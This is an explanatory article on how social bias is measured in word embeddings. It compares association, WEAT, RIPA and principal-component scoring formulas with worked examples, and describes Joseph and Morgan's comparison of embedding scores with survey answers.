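# Measuring bias in word embeddings: how identity terms, dimensions and formulas affect the result

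## How social bias is read from word vectors

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A computer program learns these numbers from a large body of text, giving similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Engineers first wanted such vectors for software that searches, sorts or translates text, but since about 2016 researchers have also used them to study society. Because the vectors are learned from what people write, the vector for a word like *nurse* or *thug* partly reflects how writers talk about nurses or thugs. Researchers can measure how close it is to the vectors of words for women or men, good or bad, and strength or weakness.

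In many cases, researchers don't yet know whether such a measurement matches what people believe. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, compared a large set of embedding measurements with survey answers and concluded that what a researcher measures affects the match more than how they measure it.

### From contexts to vectors

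One common way to learn the vectors is to predict missing words. *Speciesism in everyday language* illustrates the method with the phrase "please put the knife on the table". The program removes *knife* and has a neural network predict it from the words on either side. After each attempt, the program adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make the right answer more probable. *Fork* and *plate* fit the same gap, so over millions of attempts their vectors end up near the vector for *knife*. *Democracy* seldom fits there, so its vector ends up farther away.

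Another widely used algorithm, GloVe, starts from counts of which words occur near each other. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, used GloVe vectors built from 840 billion words of web text. The algorithm counted the neighbors of each of 2.2 million distinct words within a ten-word window and condensed the counts into 300 numbers per word. These algorithms rely on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the contexts in which a word occurs capture much of what it means.

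The information in word vectors lies in how they relate to one another, since no single number in a vector has a readable meaning. Relationships between words often show up as directions. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) give the standard example that subtracting the vector for *woman* from the vector for *man* yields roughly the same result as subtracting *queen* from *king*. If gender is approximately a direction, we can measure how far along it any other word lies.

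Counting how often *nurse* appears next to *female* can be a misleading way to measure bias, because writers tend to leave out what readers already expect. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that the phrase *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*, so a simple count would make nursing look like a man's job. An embedding reflects all the contexts that two words share, even when the words don't appear together. In the vectors they studied, which Google had trained on news articles, *nurse* is closer to *female* than to *male*.

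"Closer" usually refers to cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, one multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so doubling every number in a vector leaves the result the same.

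### One measurement and its five choices

The cosine between word vectors can show whether *nurse* is closer to *she* or to *he*. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, *nurse* is (3, 4), *she* is (4, 3) and *he* is (5, 0), so each vector has length 5. The cosine of *nurse* and *she* is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and the cosine of *nurse* and *he* is 15 / 25 = 0.60. The difference gives *nurse* a score of 0.36 toward *she*. If *engineer* is (4, −3), its cosine is 0.28 with *she* and 0.80 with *he*, so its score is 0.52 toward *he*.

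*Nurse* is near both *she* and *he* partly because nurses are people, which is why the measure subtracts one similarity from the other. According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, a word's closeness to *woman* is not in itself a bias, but a difference between its distances to *woman* and *man* suggests one.

Even this small exercise involves five choices, and every study in the field makes them, sometimes without discussion.

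| Choice | In the example | An alternative | Part of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity term: the word for a kind of person whose position is in question | *nurse* | *thug*, *senator* | what |
| Dimension: a scale of social meaning with two ends | female to male | weak to strong | what |
| Seed words: the words that mark the two ends | *she* and *he* | lists of first names | between the two |
| Scoring formula: the rule that turns vectors into a position | difference of two cosines | difference of two straight-line distances | how |
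| Embedding model: one set of vectors, with its training text, algorithm and settings | Google News vectors | GloVe vectors from web text | how |

Seed words belong partly to the measurement procedure and partly to the dimension being measured. Joseph and Morgan treat them as part of the procedure, and two researchers who both want to measure gender can indeed pick different words for it. Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred *she* and *he* to *woman* and *man* because the pronouns are frequent and have fewer other senses (*man* can also mean humankind). But a dimension in an embedding is defined only by its seed words, so changing them enough changes what the scale measures.

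The available seed words sometimes limit which dimensions a study can include. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used common surnames to represent ethnic groups. They included Asian and Hispanic Americans but left out Black Americans, who share too many surnames with White Americans for this method to work.

### Checking the scores against surveys

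A score of 0.36 toward *she* means little by itself, so researchers use surveys to check whether it matches what people think. They usually use the semantic differential, a question that asks respondents to place a word somewhere between two opposites. In Joseph and Morgan's survey, the slider for goodness ran from "bad, awful" to "good, nice", the slider for strength from "powerless, little" to "powerful, big", and the slider for gender from "Always male" to "Always female". Race does not fit between two opposites so easily, so respondents instead estimated what percentage of, for example, bullies belong to each of several groups. Averaging the answers gives each identity term a survey score to compare with its score from the embedding.

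The two sets of numbers come in different units, so researchers compare them by Pearson correlation. With x for the average survey answers and y for the embedding scores, and with x̄ and ȳ for their means across the identity terms, the formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. Subtracting the means removes the effect of where each scale puts its zero, and dividing by the standard deviations removes the effect of the units.

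A correlation between survey ratings and embedding scores can hide a shift of every score toward one gender. Suppose respondents place *nurse*, *teacher* and *engineer* at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 on a scale from male (0) to female (1), and the embedding scores are 0.10, 0.06 and −0.02, with positive numbers on the female side. The correlation is 1. Subtracting 0.2 from every embedding score puts all three occupations on the male side, but the correlation is still 1.

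Garg and colleagues found a shift of this kind. In their embeddings of American English for successive decades of the twentieth century, even occupations with equal numbers of women and men were closer to words for men. A high correlation therefore supports statements about order and relative spacing, such as "nurse is more female than engineer". It does not show how biased a particular word is, or on which side of neutral it falls.

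### Three things called bias

Authors in this field use the word *bias* for at least three things.

Bias can mean an association in the vectors, such as *nurse* lying closer to *she* than to *he*. Such an association can be harmless. Caliskan and colleagues began by showing that flower names lie closer to pleasant words than insect names do, and they note that in machine learning "bias" can simply mean prior information.

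Bias can also mean a belief that people in a society hold. Joseph and Morgan's respondents thought of thugs as bad and powerful and children as good and weak, and they estimated that 42.4 percent of thugs would be Black. Joseph and Morgan mostly call this kind of bias a "belief", which distinguishes it from the geometry of the word vectors.

The remaining meaning of bias is harm done by a system. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* says that "algorithmic bias" commonly refers to systematic offsets in output that lead to unfair outcomes. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching for a computer science student at a university. Two student pages match the search equally well except for the names, John and Mary. If the search engine relies on an embedding in which computing terms lie closer to male names, it ranks John's page above Mary's.

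Embedding measurements capture associations between word vectors. Comparing them with a survey tests whether those associations match people's beliefs. Neither method measures harm, which depends on how a system uses the vectors. Caliskan and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling the problematic associations "stereotyped" and using "prejudiced" only for actions based on them.

Beliefs also need to be separated from facts. Most nurses are women, so a female score for *nurse* might reflect employment statistics rather than a stereotype. Garg and colleagues tested this with occupations. They used census figures to predict both the embedding scores and people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job is. The parts of the scores and ratings that the census did not explain correlated at .81. The vectors evidently contain a good deal of stereotype beyond the job statistics,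 at least for gender and occupations.

### Origins, and two numbers that need correcting

Researchers developed the methods in three papers within two years. To remove gender stereotypes from embeddings, Bolukbasi and colleagues first had to measure them. They placed occupations along the direction from *he* to *she*. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the female end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* were at the male end. Ten American crowd workers per occupation judged whether it was stereotypically female, male or neutral. The positions correlated with these judgments at .51, using a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the words.

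The Implicit Association Test, from psychology, times how quickly people pair concepts, on the assumption that familiar pairings are faster. In 2017 Caliskan and colleagues adapted it into the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses cosine similarities between word vectors instead of reaction times. With it they reproduced every human result they tried, including the finding that European American names are more closely associated with pleasant words than African American names are. They also found a correlation of .90 between the gender association of 50 occupation words and the share of women in those jobs.

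Garg and colleagues then applied the approach to historical text, using a separate embedding for each decade from 1910 to 1990, and checked their scores against several old surveys. Joseph and Morgan cite two of the results as correlations of .65 for beliefs about gender and .15 for beliefs about ethnicity. The gap between the two is part of the motivation for their question of why some dimensions are easier to measure than others. In Garg and colleagues' paper, however, the figures (.655 and .146) are values of r², the square of the correlation. The correlations themselves are about .81 and .38, so there is still a gap, but the correlation for ethnicity is stronger than .15 suggests.

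The gender and ethnicity figures are also hard to compare because they come from different rated words, texts and respondents. The gender figure uses occupations that crowd workers had rated for stereotype, scored in the Google News vectors. The ethnicity figure uses personality traits that Princeton undergraduates attributed to Chinese people in surveys published in 1933, 1951 and 1969, scored in embeddings of the matching decades. Garg and colleagues also tested gender on personality traits, using 230 adjectives from surveys of 1977 and 1990. They report an r² of at least .095 for that test, so the correlation could be as low as about .31, which is below the figure for ethnicity. The choice of rated words may therefore account for as much of the gap as the choice between gender and ethnicity.

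### Current use

Large language models have since replaced these vectors in most of the software that used them, but researchers still use the bias measurements. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) lists applications to clinical notes, legal opinions, court proceedings and travel writing, as well as versions of the test for images and speech.

Word vectors remain well suited to studying historical attitudes, since people from the past can no longer be surveyed. In *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained yearly embeddings on Japanese books and magazines from 1900 to 1998 and scored words by the same difference of cosines as in the *nurse* example. Words for work and politics moved away from female terms before 1945 and toward them afterwards, while words for the home showed no significant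 trend. As a check, they compared the scores of 18 occupations with the share of women in each and found a correlation of .364. That is far below the .90 that Caliskan and colleagues obtained for American occupations, although the language, texts, period and list of jobs all differ.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, used WEAT alongside a direct test of model behavior. They had six language models act as recruiters and rate, from 1 to 10, how well a job suited candidates who were identical except for gender or race. Advertisements full of words like *competitive* and *decisive* lowered the ratings of female candidates. The WEAT results agreed with the ratings, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Kitahara and Yamaguchi interpret these associations in the word vectors as corroborating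 the ratings, which provide the evidence of unequal treatment.

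## The scoring formulas and the algebra that links them

A scoring formula turns a word's vector into a position on a dimension. Joseph and Morgan compared five published formulas and two hybrids, most of which are closely related. Some subtract similarities, some subtract distances, and others find a direction in the vector space and measure how far along it a word lies.

How similar two scoring formulas are affects how much we can learn by comparing them. Survey accuracy, the correlation between embedding scores and survey answers, does not depend on the scores' units or zero point. Two formulas that differ only in these ways have exactly the same survey accuracy, so survey answers can't be used to tell which is better.

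In a two-dimensional example small enough to check by hand, *he* is (1, 0) and *she* is (0, 1), so they are at right angles. Three occupations have vectors of length 1 that lie between them, with *engineer* 20 degrees from *he*, *teacher* 50 degrees and *nurse* 70 degrees. Positive scores arbitrarily mean "closer to *he*".

### The association score

Let A be the seed words at one end of a dimension and B the seed words at the other. The association score of a word w extends the earlier difference of two cosines to whole lists of seed words:

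s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The cosine of *engineer* with *he* is cos 20° = .94, and its cosine with *she* is cos 70° = .34, so *engineer* scores .94 − .34 = .60. *Teacher* scores −.12 and *nurse* −.60.

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, write this more compactly. They scale all vectors to length 1, which turns each cosine into a plain dot product, the top half of the cosine formula. The average of several dot products with w equals one dot product with the average vector. With Ā and B̄ for the averages of the two sets of seed vectors, the score becomes

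s(w, A, B) = w · (Ā − B̄)

Joseph and Morgan list the averaged-cosine formula under the name of Swinger and colleagues. For a dimension with two ends, it equals the association score that Caliskan and colleagues introduced earlier.

When Caliskan and colleagues compared occupation words with employment figures, they divided each word's association score by the standard deviation of that word's cosines with all the seed words. This divisor differs from word to word, so the variant is not a constant multiple of the association score and can rank words differently. It also needs several seed words at each end. With only one, the standard deviation is half the gap between the two cosines, and every word scores exactly 2 or −2. *Teacher* and *nurse* would then tie at −2, although *nurse* is much closer to *she*.

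### WEAT's effect size and permutation test

WEAT compares two groups of words, X and Y, which have to be the same size. They might be flower names and insect names, with pleasant and unpleasant words as seeds. (Papers on WEAT call X and Y the target words and the seeds the attribute words.) The test statistic adds up the association scores in each group and subtracts one total from the other:

S = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

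The effect size d uses averages instead of totals, and divides their difference by the standard deviation of the scores of all the words in both groups:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

If we add *pilot* to the example, at 30 degrees from *he* and with a score of .37, we can compare *engineer* and *pilot* with *teacher* and *nurse*. The group averages are .48 and −.36, which differ by .84. The standard deviation of the four scores is .46, so d is 1.83.

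Caliskan and colleagues' effect size of 1.81 for male and female names with career and family words is about nine tenths of the largest possible value, which is 2 for groups of equal size. WEAT's d divides the distance between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation of all the scores combined. Moving the groups apart also increases that standard deviation, which for groups of equal size is always at least half the distance between the averages. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) mention the limit in a footnote to *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the WEAT paper. Cohen's d, the statistic from psychology on which WEAT's d is modeled, usually divides by the spread within the groups and has no such limit.

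Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) prove in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that with one word in each group, d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference between the two words. Their proof divides by the number of words when computing the standard deviation. Some statistical software divides by one less than that number, which lowers d in the four-word example to 1.58. With 16 words, the maximum drops only slightly, to 1.94.

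WEAT also includes a permutation test, which estimates how easily a random regrouping of the same words could produce a larger difference. The program pools X and Y, splits the pool into two equal halves in every possible way and computes S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits in which S is larger than the value for the real groups. (Caliskan and colleagues' text describes shuffling the attribute words, but their formula shuffles the target words.)

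In the four-word example there are six possible splits, and none has a larger S than the real one, so p is 0. This is weak evidence, because a random split has a one-in-six chance of matching the real one. Two groups of eight words allow 12,870 splits. Two groups of 25, as in the test of flowers and insects, allow about 126 trillion, so a program has to sample them or use an approximation.

Even a reliable p-value has a narrow meaning. As Caliskan and colleagues stress, the "subjects" of the test are words, so the result doesn't measure how much people differ in their associations. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that the test doesn't account for how often the words occurred together in the training text. An association based on few co-occurrences is more likely to be accidental, but the finished vectors don't contain the counts needed to identify such associations.

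The compact form of the association score also gives a compact form of the test statistic. With n words in each group,

S = n (X̄ − Ȳ) · (Ā − B̄)

*Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, from the documentation of the software toolkit Responsibly, derives a version of this equation and interprets WEAT as a comparison of two directions, such as insects to flowers and unpleasant to pleasant. If all four word lists are the same length, swapping the target words with the seed words leaves S unchanged but can change d and p, which also depend on how much the scores vary among the target words.

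### Cosine with the mean difference

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, start from pairs of opposites such as *man* and *woman*, *he* and *she*, or *him* and *her*. Each pair's difference is one estimate of the gender direction, and averaging n of them gives the mean difference m:

m = (1/n) [(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (aₙ − bₙ)]

A word's score is then cos(w, m). When Kozlowski and colleagues scored sports this way, *softball* and *tennis* fell on the feminine side, *boxing* and *hockey* on the masculine side, and *soccer* near the middle. *Online images amplify gender bias* uses the same method, with seeds such as *woman* and *man*, to score 3,495 social categories from the lexical database WordNet.

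The three-word example has one pair, so m is *he* minus *she*, or (1, −1), which has length √2. The scores are .42 for *engineer*, −.09 for *teacher* and −.42 for *nurse*, each equal to the word's association score divided by √2.

The same relation holds for any number of pairs. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so m = Ā − B̄. With all word vectors scaled to length 1, the association score is w · m, and the cosine is w · m divided by the length of m. Therefore

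s(w, A, B) = ‖m‖ cos(w, m)

The length of m depends only on the seed words, so it is the same for every word scored. The two scores therefore correlate perfectly and have the same survey accuracy in every data set. They also give the same d, because the constant cancels between the numerator and the denominator. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) makes the same point for a single seed pair and treats the measures of Bolukbasi and colleagues and of Caliskan and colleagues as the same measure.

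The pairing therefore does not affect this formula. Matching *he* with *woman* and *man* with *she* gives the same m as the natural pairs, because m depends only on the two averages.

The constant does matter when a study compares the size of scores across dimensions. For a single pair, its square is 2 minus twice the cosine between the two seed words, so the constant is 1.41 for seeds at right angles but only .89 for seeds with a cosine of .6. A word with a cosine projection of .42 on both dimensions would have an association score of .60 on the first and .38 on the second, so the two biases would be equal by cosine projection but the first would be much larger by association score.

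Kozlowski and colleagues mention a version for which the equivalence would not hold. Each pair would get its own weight, chosen to best predict survey answers. This would raise the correlation with that survey, but they consider the method fragile for historical texts, because no survey exists from which to learn the weights.

### Difference of distances

Garg and colleagues average the seed vectors at each end and measure the straight-line distance from the word to both averages. For one word, the score is

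D(w) = ‖w − B̄‖ − ‖w − Ā‖

The score is positive when the word is closer to A. The score for a list of words uses their average distances. In the example, *engineer* lies 1.15 from *she* and .35 from *he*, so it scores .80. *Teacher* scores −.16 and *nurse* −.80.

To connect distances with dot products, square them. The squared distance from w to Ā is ‖w‖² − 2w · Ā + ‖Ā‖², and the same holds for B̄. When we subtract one from the other, ‖w‖² cancels. The difference between two numbers equals the difference between their squares divided by their sum, which gives

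D(w) = [2w · (Ā − B̄) + ‖B̄‖² − ‖Ā‖²] / [‖w − B̄‖ + ‖w − Ā‖]

With unit vectors, w · (Ā − B̄) is the association score again. Two things keep D from being an exact multiple of it.

The term ‖B̄‖² − ‖Ā‖² is the same for every word, and it is 0 in the example because both seeds have length 1. But the average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way, and it gets shorter as they differ more. Suppose the average of the male seeds has length .9 and the average of the more varied female seeds has length .8. A word at right angles to both averages has an association score of 0, but its D is −.06, which puts it on the female side. This shift would hardly change a correlation between the two scores.

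The other complication is the denominator, which changes from word to word. In the example it barely changes, from 1.49 for *engineer* and *nurse* to 1.53 for *teacher*, so D and the association score correlate above .999. The denominator varies more when some words are near the seeds and others are far away. For example, a word with cosines of .6 and .5 with *he* and *she* and a word with cosines of .1 and 0 both have an association score of .10, but their distance scores are .11 and .07. The denominator should vary less across a list of only words for people than across a list that mixes people with, say, sports and foods.

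| Word | Angle from *he* | Association score | Cosine with mean difference | Difference of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *engineer* | 20° | .60 | .42 | .80 |
| *teacher* | 50° | −.12 | −.09 | −.16 |
| *nurse* | 70° | −.60 | −.42 | −.80 |

### The first principal component

The first principal component of a set of points is the direction along which the points vary most. Bolukbasi and colleagues used it to combine ten gender pairs, such as *she* and *he* or *Mary* and *John*, into one gender direction, g. They subtracted each pair's midpoint from both of its vectors, which left two points on opposite sides of zero, each half the pair's difference away from it. The gender direction g is the first principal component of the resulting twenty points, and the score of a word with vector w is cos(w, g).

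Bolukbasi and colleagues also defined a measure for a whole embedding, called direct bias. It averages the size of cos(w, g), ignoring its sign, over words that ought to be neutral. An exponent c sets how strictly it treats small deviations. For 327 occupations, with c = 1, the result was .08. Dropping the sign means that direct bias shows how gendered the occupations are overall, but not which way any of them leans. (Their individual occupation scores, described earlier, used only *he* and *she*.)

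With one pair, g is the difference between the two seeds, so this formula agrees perfectly with the association score. With several pairs, they can disagree. Among all directions of length 1, the mean difference gives the one along which the pair differences have the largest sum, while the first principal component gives the one along which their squares have the largest sum. Squaring removes the signs, so the component can be a direction along which the pairs differ strongly but in opposite ways.

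Suppose the first number in each vector encodes gender and the second encodes something else, perhaps age. If two seed pairs have the differences (.6, .3) and (.6, −.3), the mean difference is (.6, 0), which points along the gender axis. The squares add up to .72 along that axis and .18 along the other, so the first principal component also points along the gender axis. If the differences are instead (.3, .6) and (.3, −.6), the mean difference, (.3, 0), still points along the gender axis. But the squares now add up to .18 along that axis and .72 along the other, so the first principal component is at right angles to the mean difference, and a formula that uses this component would score words by age.

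The pair differences were not parallel in the real vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied. Some seed words have additional meanings (one can *grandfather* a regulation), different pairs carry different associations, and word counts from any finite text are noisy. Even so, a single component explained most of the variance in their ten gender differences, far more than any other, so the principal component and the mean difference should be close for gender with these pairs. They may not be close for other dimensions or for less closely matched pairs.

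Software can also produce the wrong direction, because standard programs for principal components first subtract the average of the points. The average of Bolukbasi and colleagues' centered pairs is already zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. But Ethayarajh and colleagues describe their direction as the first principal component of the pair differences. For these, the program has to skip the centering step, which would remove the mean difference. In the first example above, centering leaves (0, .3) and (0, −.3), and the gender axis is gone.

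### RIPA and the length of a word

All the formulas so far can work with vectors of length 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue against this scaling, and their relational inner product association (RIPA) keeps the original lengths. It is the dot product of the word vector with a direction r of length 1, the first principal component of the pair differences:

RIPA(w) = w · r = ‖w‖ cos(w, r)

The score can therefore range from minus to plus the length of the word's vector. For a single pair, r is the difference between the two seed vectors, scaled to length 1. In the three-word example, where every vector has length 1, RIPA gives the same scores as the cosine: .42, −.09 and −.42.

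Doubling the length of *nurse* without changing its direction leaves its association score at −.60 and its cosine with the mean difference at −.42, but changes its RIPA score to −.85. By RIPA, *nurse* now appears twice as far from neutral as *engineer*. Across the three words, the correlation between RIPA and the cosine falls from 1 to .97. The difference of distances changes only from −.80 to −.79, because the longer vector increases both the numerator and the denominator of that score.

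The case for keeping the lengths comes from how the vectors arise. Skip-gram with negative sampling, one of the algorithms in the word2vec family, implicitly compresses a table of co-occurrence statistics, much as GloVe does. Dot products between the original vectors recover that table approximately. Scaling the vectors to length 1 discards part of the information. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that, if the compression lost nothing and a few further conditions held, RIPA with one seed pair would be proportional to

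log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)]

Here p(w | x) is the probability of finding the word w near the seed x, and p(w | y) is the probability of finding it near the seed y. A score of zero means that *nurse* is equally probable near *he* and near *she*.

Cosines lack this property because they also divide by the lengths of the seed vectors. For example, let *he* be (2, 0), *she* be (0, 1) and a neutral word be (.45, .89). The word's dot product with both seeds is .89, so its RIPA is 0. But its cosines with them are .45 and .89, so its association score is −.45. In practice, a vector's squared length grows with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the association score is unbiased in this sense only if the two seed words are equally common. They concede that the usual gender pairs nearly meet this condition, and that lists such as pleasant and unpleasant words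 may not.

In real vectors, a RIPA score only approximates the value that word counts in the training text imply. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and averaged scores over ten gender pairs, with negative scores on the female side. They found that *nurse* scored −1.05, while the counts in the text implied −.19. They attribute such gaps to the algorithm, which also draws words together when they merely share many neighbors.

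RIPA keeps the length of word vectors, which may also be a disadvantage when its scores are compared with surveys. If the vectors for two occupation words point in the same direction but one word is more common, RIPA will usually place the more common word further from neutral, though survey respondents have no obvious reason to do so.

RIPA also needs paired seeds, so *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) reports no RIPA scores for indirect stereotypes, which link words through associations such as *strong* and *emotional*. For direct gender bias, the paper computes a score for every pairing of a feminine and a masculine word and reports the minimum, median and maximum.

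### Seven formulas, two decisions

Joseph and Morgan's two hybrids apply RIPA's projection to a direction built from seed averages, following either Garg and colleagues or Kozlowski and colleagues. With the same paired seeds, the difference of the averages is the average of the differences, so the two hybrids should coincide. For a dimension with two ends, all seven formulas then fit into four cells:

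| Direction | Vector lengths removed | Vector lengths kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference of the seeds | Association score; cosine with the mean difference; nearly, the difference of distances | Both hybrids |
| First principal component of the pairs | Cosine with the principal component | RIPA |

The comparison therefore tests two decisions: how to find the direction and whether to keep the vector lengths. With a single seed pair, only the decision about length remains. Part of the agreement among the formulas is mathematically necessary and would appear with any survey and any embedding, so it isn't evidence that the choice of measurement method generally makes little difference.

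Formulas outside the table could behave differently. Joseph and Morgan left out supervised methods, which learn from words with known positions, because such training data are not always available. Zhang and colleagues also tested a measure that counts the gendered words among a word's nearest neighbors. Multiplying that count by a constant does not convert it into a projection.

### Dimensions with more than two groups

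Formulas built on pairs are hard to apply to race. Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they restrict their analysis to the direction from Black to White, and that pairs such as Hispanic and White capture other meaningful relations. Joseph and Morgan's survey had five groups, so they had to adapt these formulas, comparing White with Black and each of the other groups with White.

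As a result, the Black score from a pair-based formula is the White score with the sign reversed, so the two contain the same information. The survey percentages are not tied together in this way. Respondents might give two occupations the same percentage of White people but different percentages of Black people, because they expect more Asian people in one of them.

Garg and colleagues avoid this by comparing each group with the average of the others. For three groups with average seed vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃, a word's score for the first group is

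½ (‖w − v₂‖ + ‖w − v₃‖) − ‖w − v₁‖

Swinger and colleagues generalize WEAT in a similar way, by subtracting the average of all the groups from each group's average. With two groups, this only halves the ordinary difference. With three, it gives two thirds of the difference between one group's average and the average of the other two.

With three groups, the result can depend on whether one group is compared with a single other group or with the average of the other two. For example, two occupations might both have a cosine of .6 with Asian surnames. The first has a cosine of 0 with White surnames and .8 with Hispanic surnames, while the second has .8 with White surnames and 0 with Hispanic surnames. Compared with White surnames alone, the first occupation scores .6 toward Asian and the second scores −.2. Compared with the average of the other two groups, both score .2. Garg and colleagues'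 distance formula also gives both the same score, .13.

Comparing with an average also means that a word close to two groups and far from the third can score highly for both. In Garg and colleagues' results, *mason* is among the ten occupations most associated with Hispanic surnames and among the ten most associated with White surnames.

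## The survey comparison behind the claim

Joseph and Morgan combined these seven formulas with twelve embedding models and several lists of seed words, and correlated the resulting scores with survey answers. They then asked which choice had changed the correlation most. Their conclusion that "what" matters more than "how" therefore depends on which options they included and which choices they counted as "how".

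### The survey

The survey covers 57 identity terms. Fifty-four of them form nine groups of six, and the other three (*principal*, *scientist* and *coach*) are random additions. Five groups each relate to one institution: politics, family, law, medicine or business. Three groups each vary by gender, age or race, with terms such as *lady*, *toddler* and *Hispanic*. The last group contains terms for disliked people: *thug*, *idiot*, *jerk*, *goon*, *punk* and *bully*. Every term had to be common in English and mainly name a kind of person, which ruled out *suspect* because it is more often a verb. The analysis covers 56 of the terms, omitting *police officer* because some embedding models have no vector for a two-word phrase.

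The respondents were US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Of the 252 who finished, five failed attention checks, leaving 247. Each rated four randomly chosen terms. Joseph and Morgan report 15 respondents per term, although 247 people rating four terms each works out to about 17. Either way, each survey score averages only a small number of answers.

Seven questions produced seventeen dimensions. Three questions were about goodness, strength and activity, which social psychologists call Evaluation, Potency and Activity, and two were about age and gender. The question on race had five sliders, one for each group, each starting at 20 percent. For the last question, respondents rated how strongly thinking about bullies, for example, led them to think about each of seven institutions: family, politics, justice, medicine, business, education and religion.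 The scale ran from "Not at all" to "Immediate response".

Some terms have no score on some dimensions. Pilot respondents were confused by questions such as what percentage of white people are White, so Joseph and Morgan dropped the race question for five terms and the gender question for *man*, *woman*, *guy*, *lady*, *boy* and *girl*. The gender correlations therefore use 50 terms, which still include *mother*, *son* and four other family words that are gendered by definition.

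Joseph and Morgan treat the averages as beliefs of American culture in general, and did not record the age, gender or race of these respondents. They justify this with earlier research in which people within a culture agreed on most beliefs of this kind. Their own data offer some support, since most of their averages for goodness, strength and activity were close to those from a 2015 survey by Smith-Lovin and Robinson.

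That 2015 survey is also one of three older data sets they used to check whether their results held elsewhere. The other two are the gender ratings of occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues collected, and ratings of nationalities and occupations on the "Big Five" personality traits (such as agreeableness and neuroticism), which Agarwal and colleagues published in 2019.

| Survey data | Identity terms analyzed | Dimensions |
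|---|---|---|
| Joseph and Morgan | 56 | 17 |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 287 | 1 (gender) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 195 | 5 (personality traits) |
| Smith-Lovin and Robinson | 654 | 3 (goodness, strength, activity) |

### The embedding measurements

All twelve embedding models were publicly available. Eight are GloVe models: three trained on 27 billion words of Twitter posts, four on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news, and one on 840 billion words of web text. The other four are the Google News vectors, two models made with the FastText algorithm, and NumberBatch, which also draws on ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge.

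Six of the models use 300 numbers per word, and the other six use between 50 and 200. The smaller six are all GloVe models trained on Twitter or on Wikipedia and news. A poor result for a small model could therefore come from its size, its algorithm or its training text. Only comparisons between GloVe models trained on the same text, such as the Twitter models with 50 and 200 numbers per word, isolate the effect of size.

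For seed words, Joseph and Morgan used the words on the survey sliders (*powerless*, *little*, *powerful* and *big* for strength), in some cases the same words plus others from a thesaurus, and lists from earlier papers where these existed.

The comparison uses the five published formulas and two hybrids already described. The formulas that need pairs of opposites were awkward to apply to institutions as well as to race, because an institution such as medicine has no natural opposite. Joseph and Morgan compared family with politics, and every other institution with family. This creates the same problem as with White and Black, because a word's politics score is just its family score with the sign reversed.

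If every model was combined with every formula, one list of seed words for one dimension produced 12 × 7 = 84 correlations, and the seventeen dimensions of the new survey produced at least 1,428.

### A regression with correlations as its data

To separate the effects of the choices, Joseph and Morgan ran a linear regression, which predicts an outcome by adding up contributions from several factors. Each data point is one complete measurement, such as gender measured in the Google News vectors with *he* and *she* as seeds and the association score as the formula. The outcome is that measurement's survey accuracy:

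survey accuracy = baseline + effect of dimension + effect of embedding model + effect of seed words + effect of formula + error

Each effect is a difference from a reference option, which counts as zero. The reference options are politics for the dimension, the FastText model trained on web text for the embedding model, Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender words for the seeds, and Garg and colleagues' difference of distances for the formula. Together they are only a baseline and don't describe a real measurement, because nobody would measure politics with *he* and *she*.

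Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline correlation is .70, that replacing politics with age lowers it by .40, and that replacing the FastText model with a small Twitter model lowers it by .20. The regression then predicts a correlation of .10 for age in the Twitter model, before any adjustment for seeds and formula. It also predicts that switching to the Twitter model lowers the correlation by .20 on every other dimension, because the regression assigns each model a single effect for all dimensions.

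Choosing a different reference option shifts all the effects in its group by the same amount. For example, if the worst embedding model were the reference, every other model would appear to improve the correlation. The gaps between options would stay the same, so they are the right basis for comparing how much each choice affects the correlation.

### Average agreement

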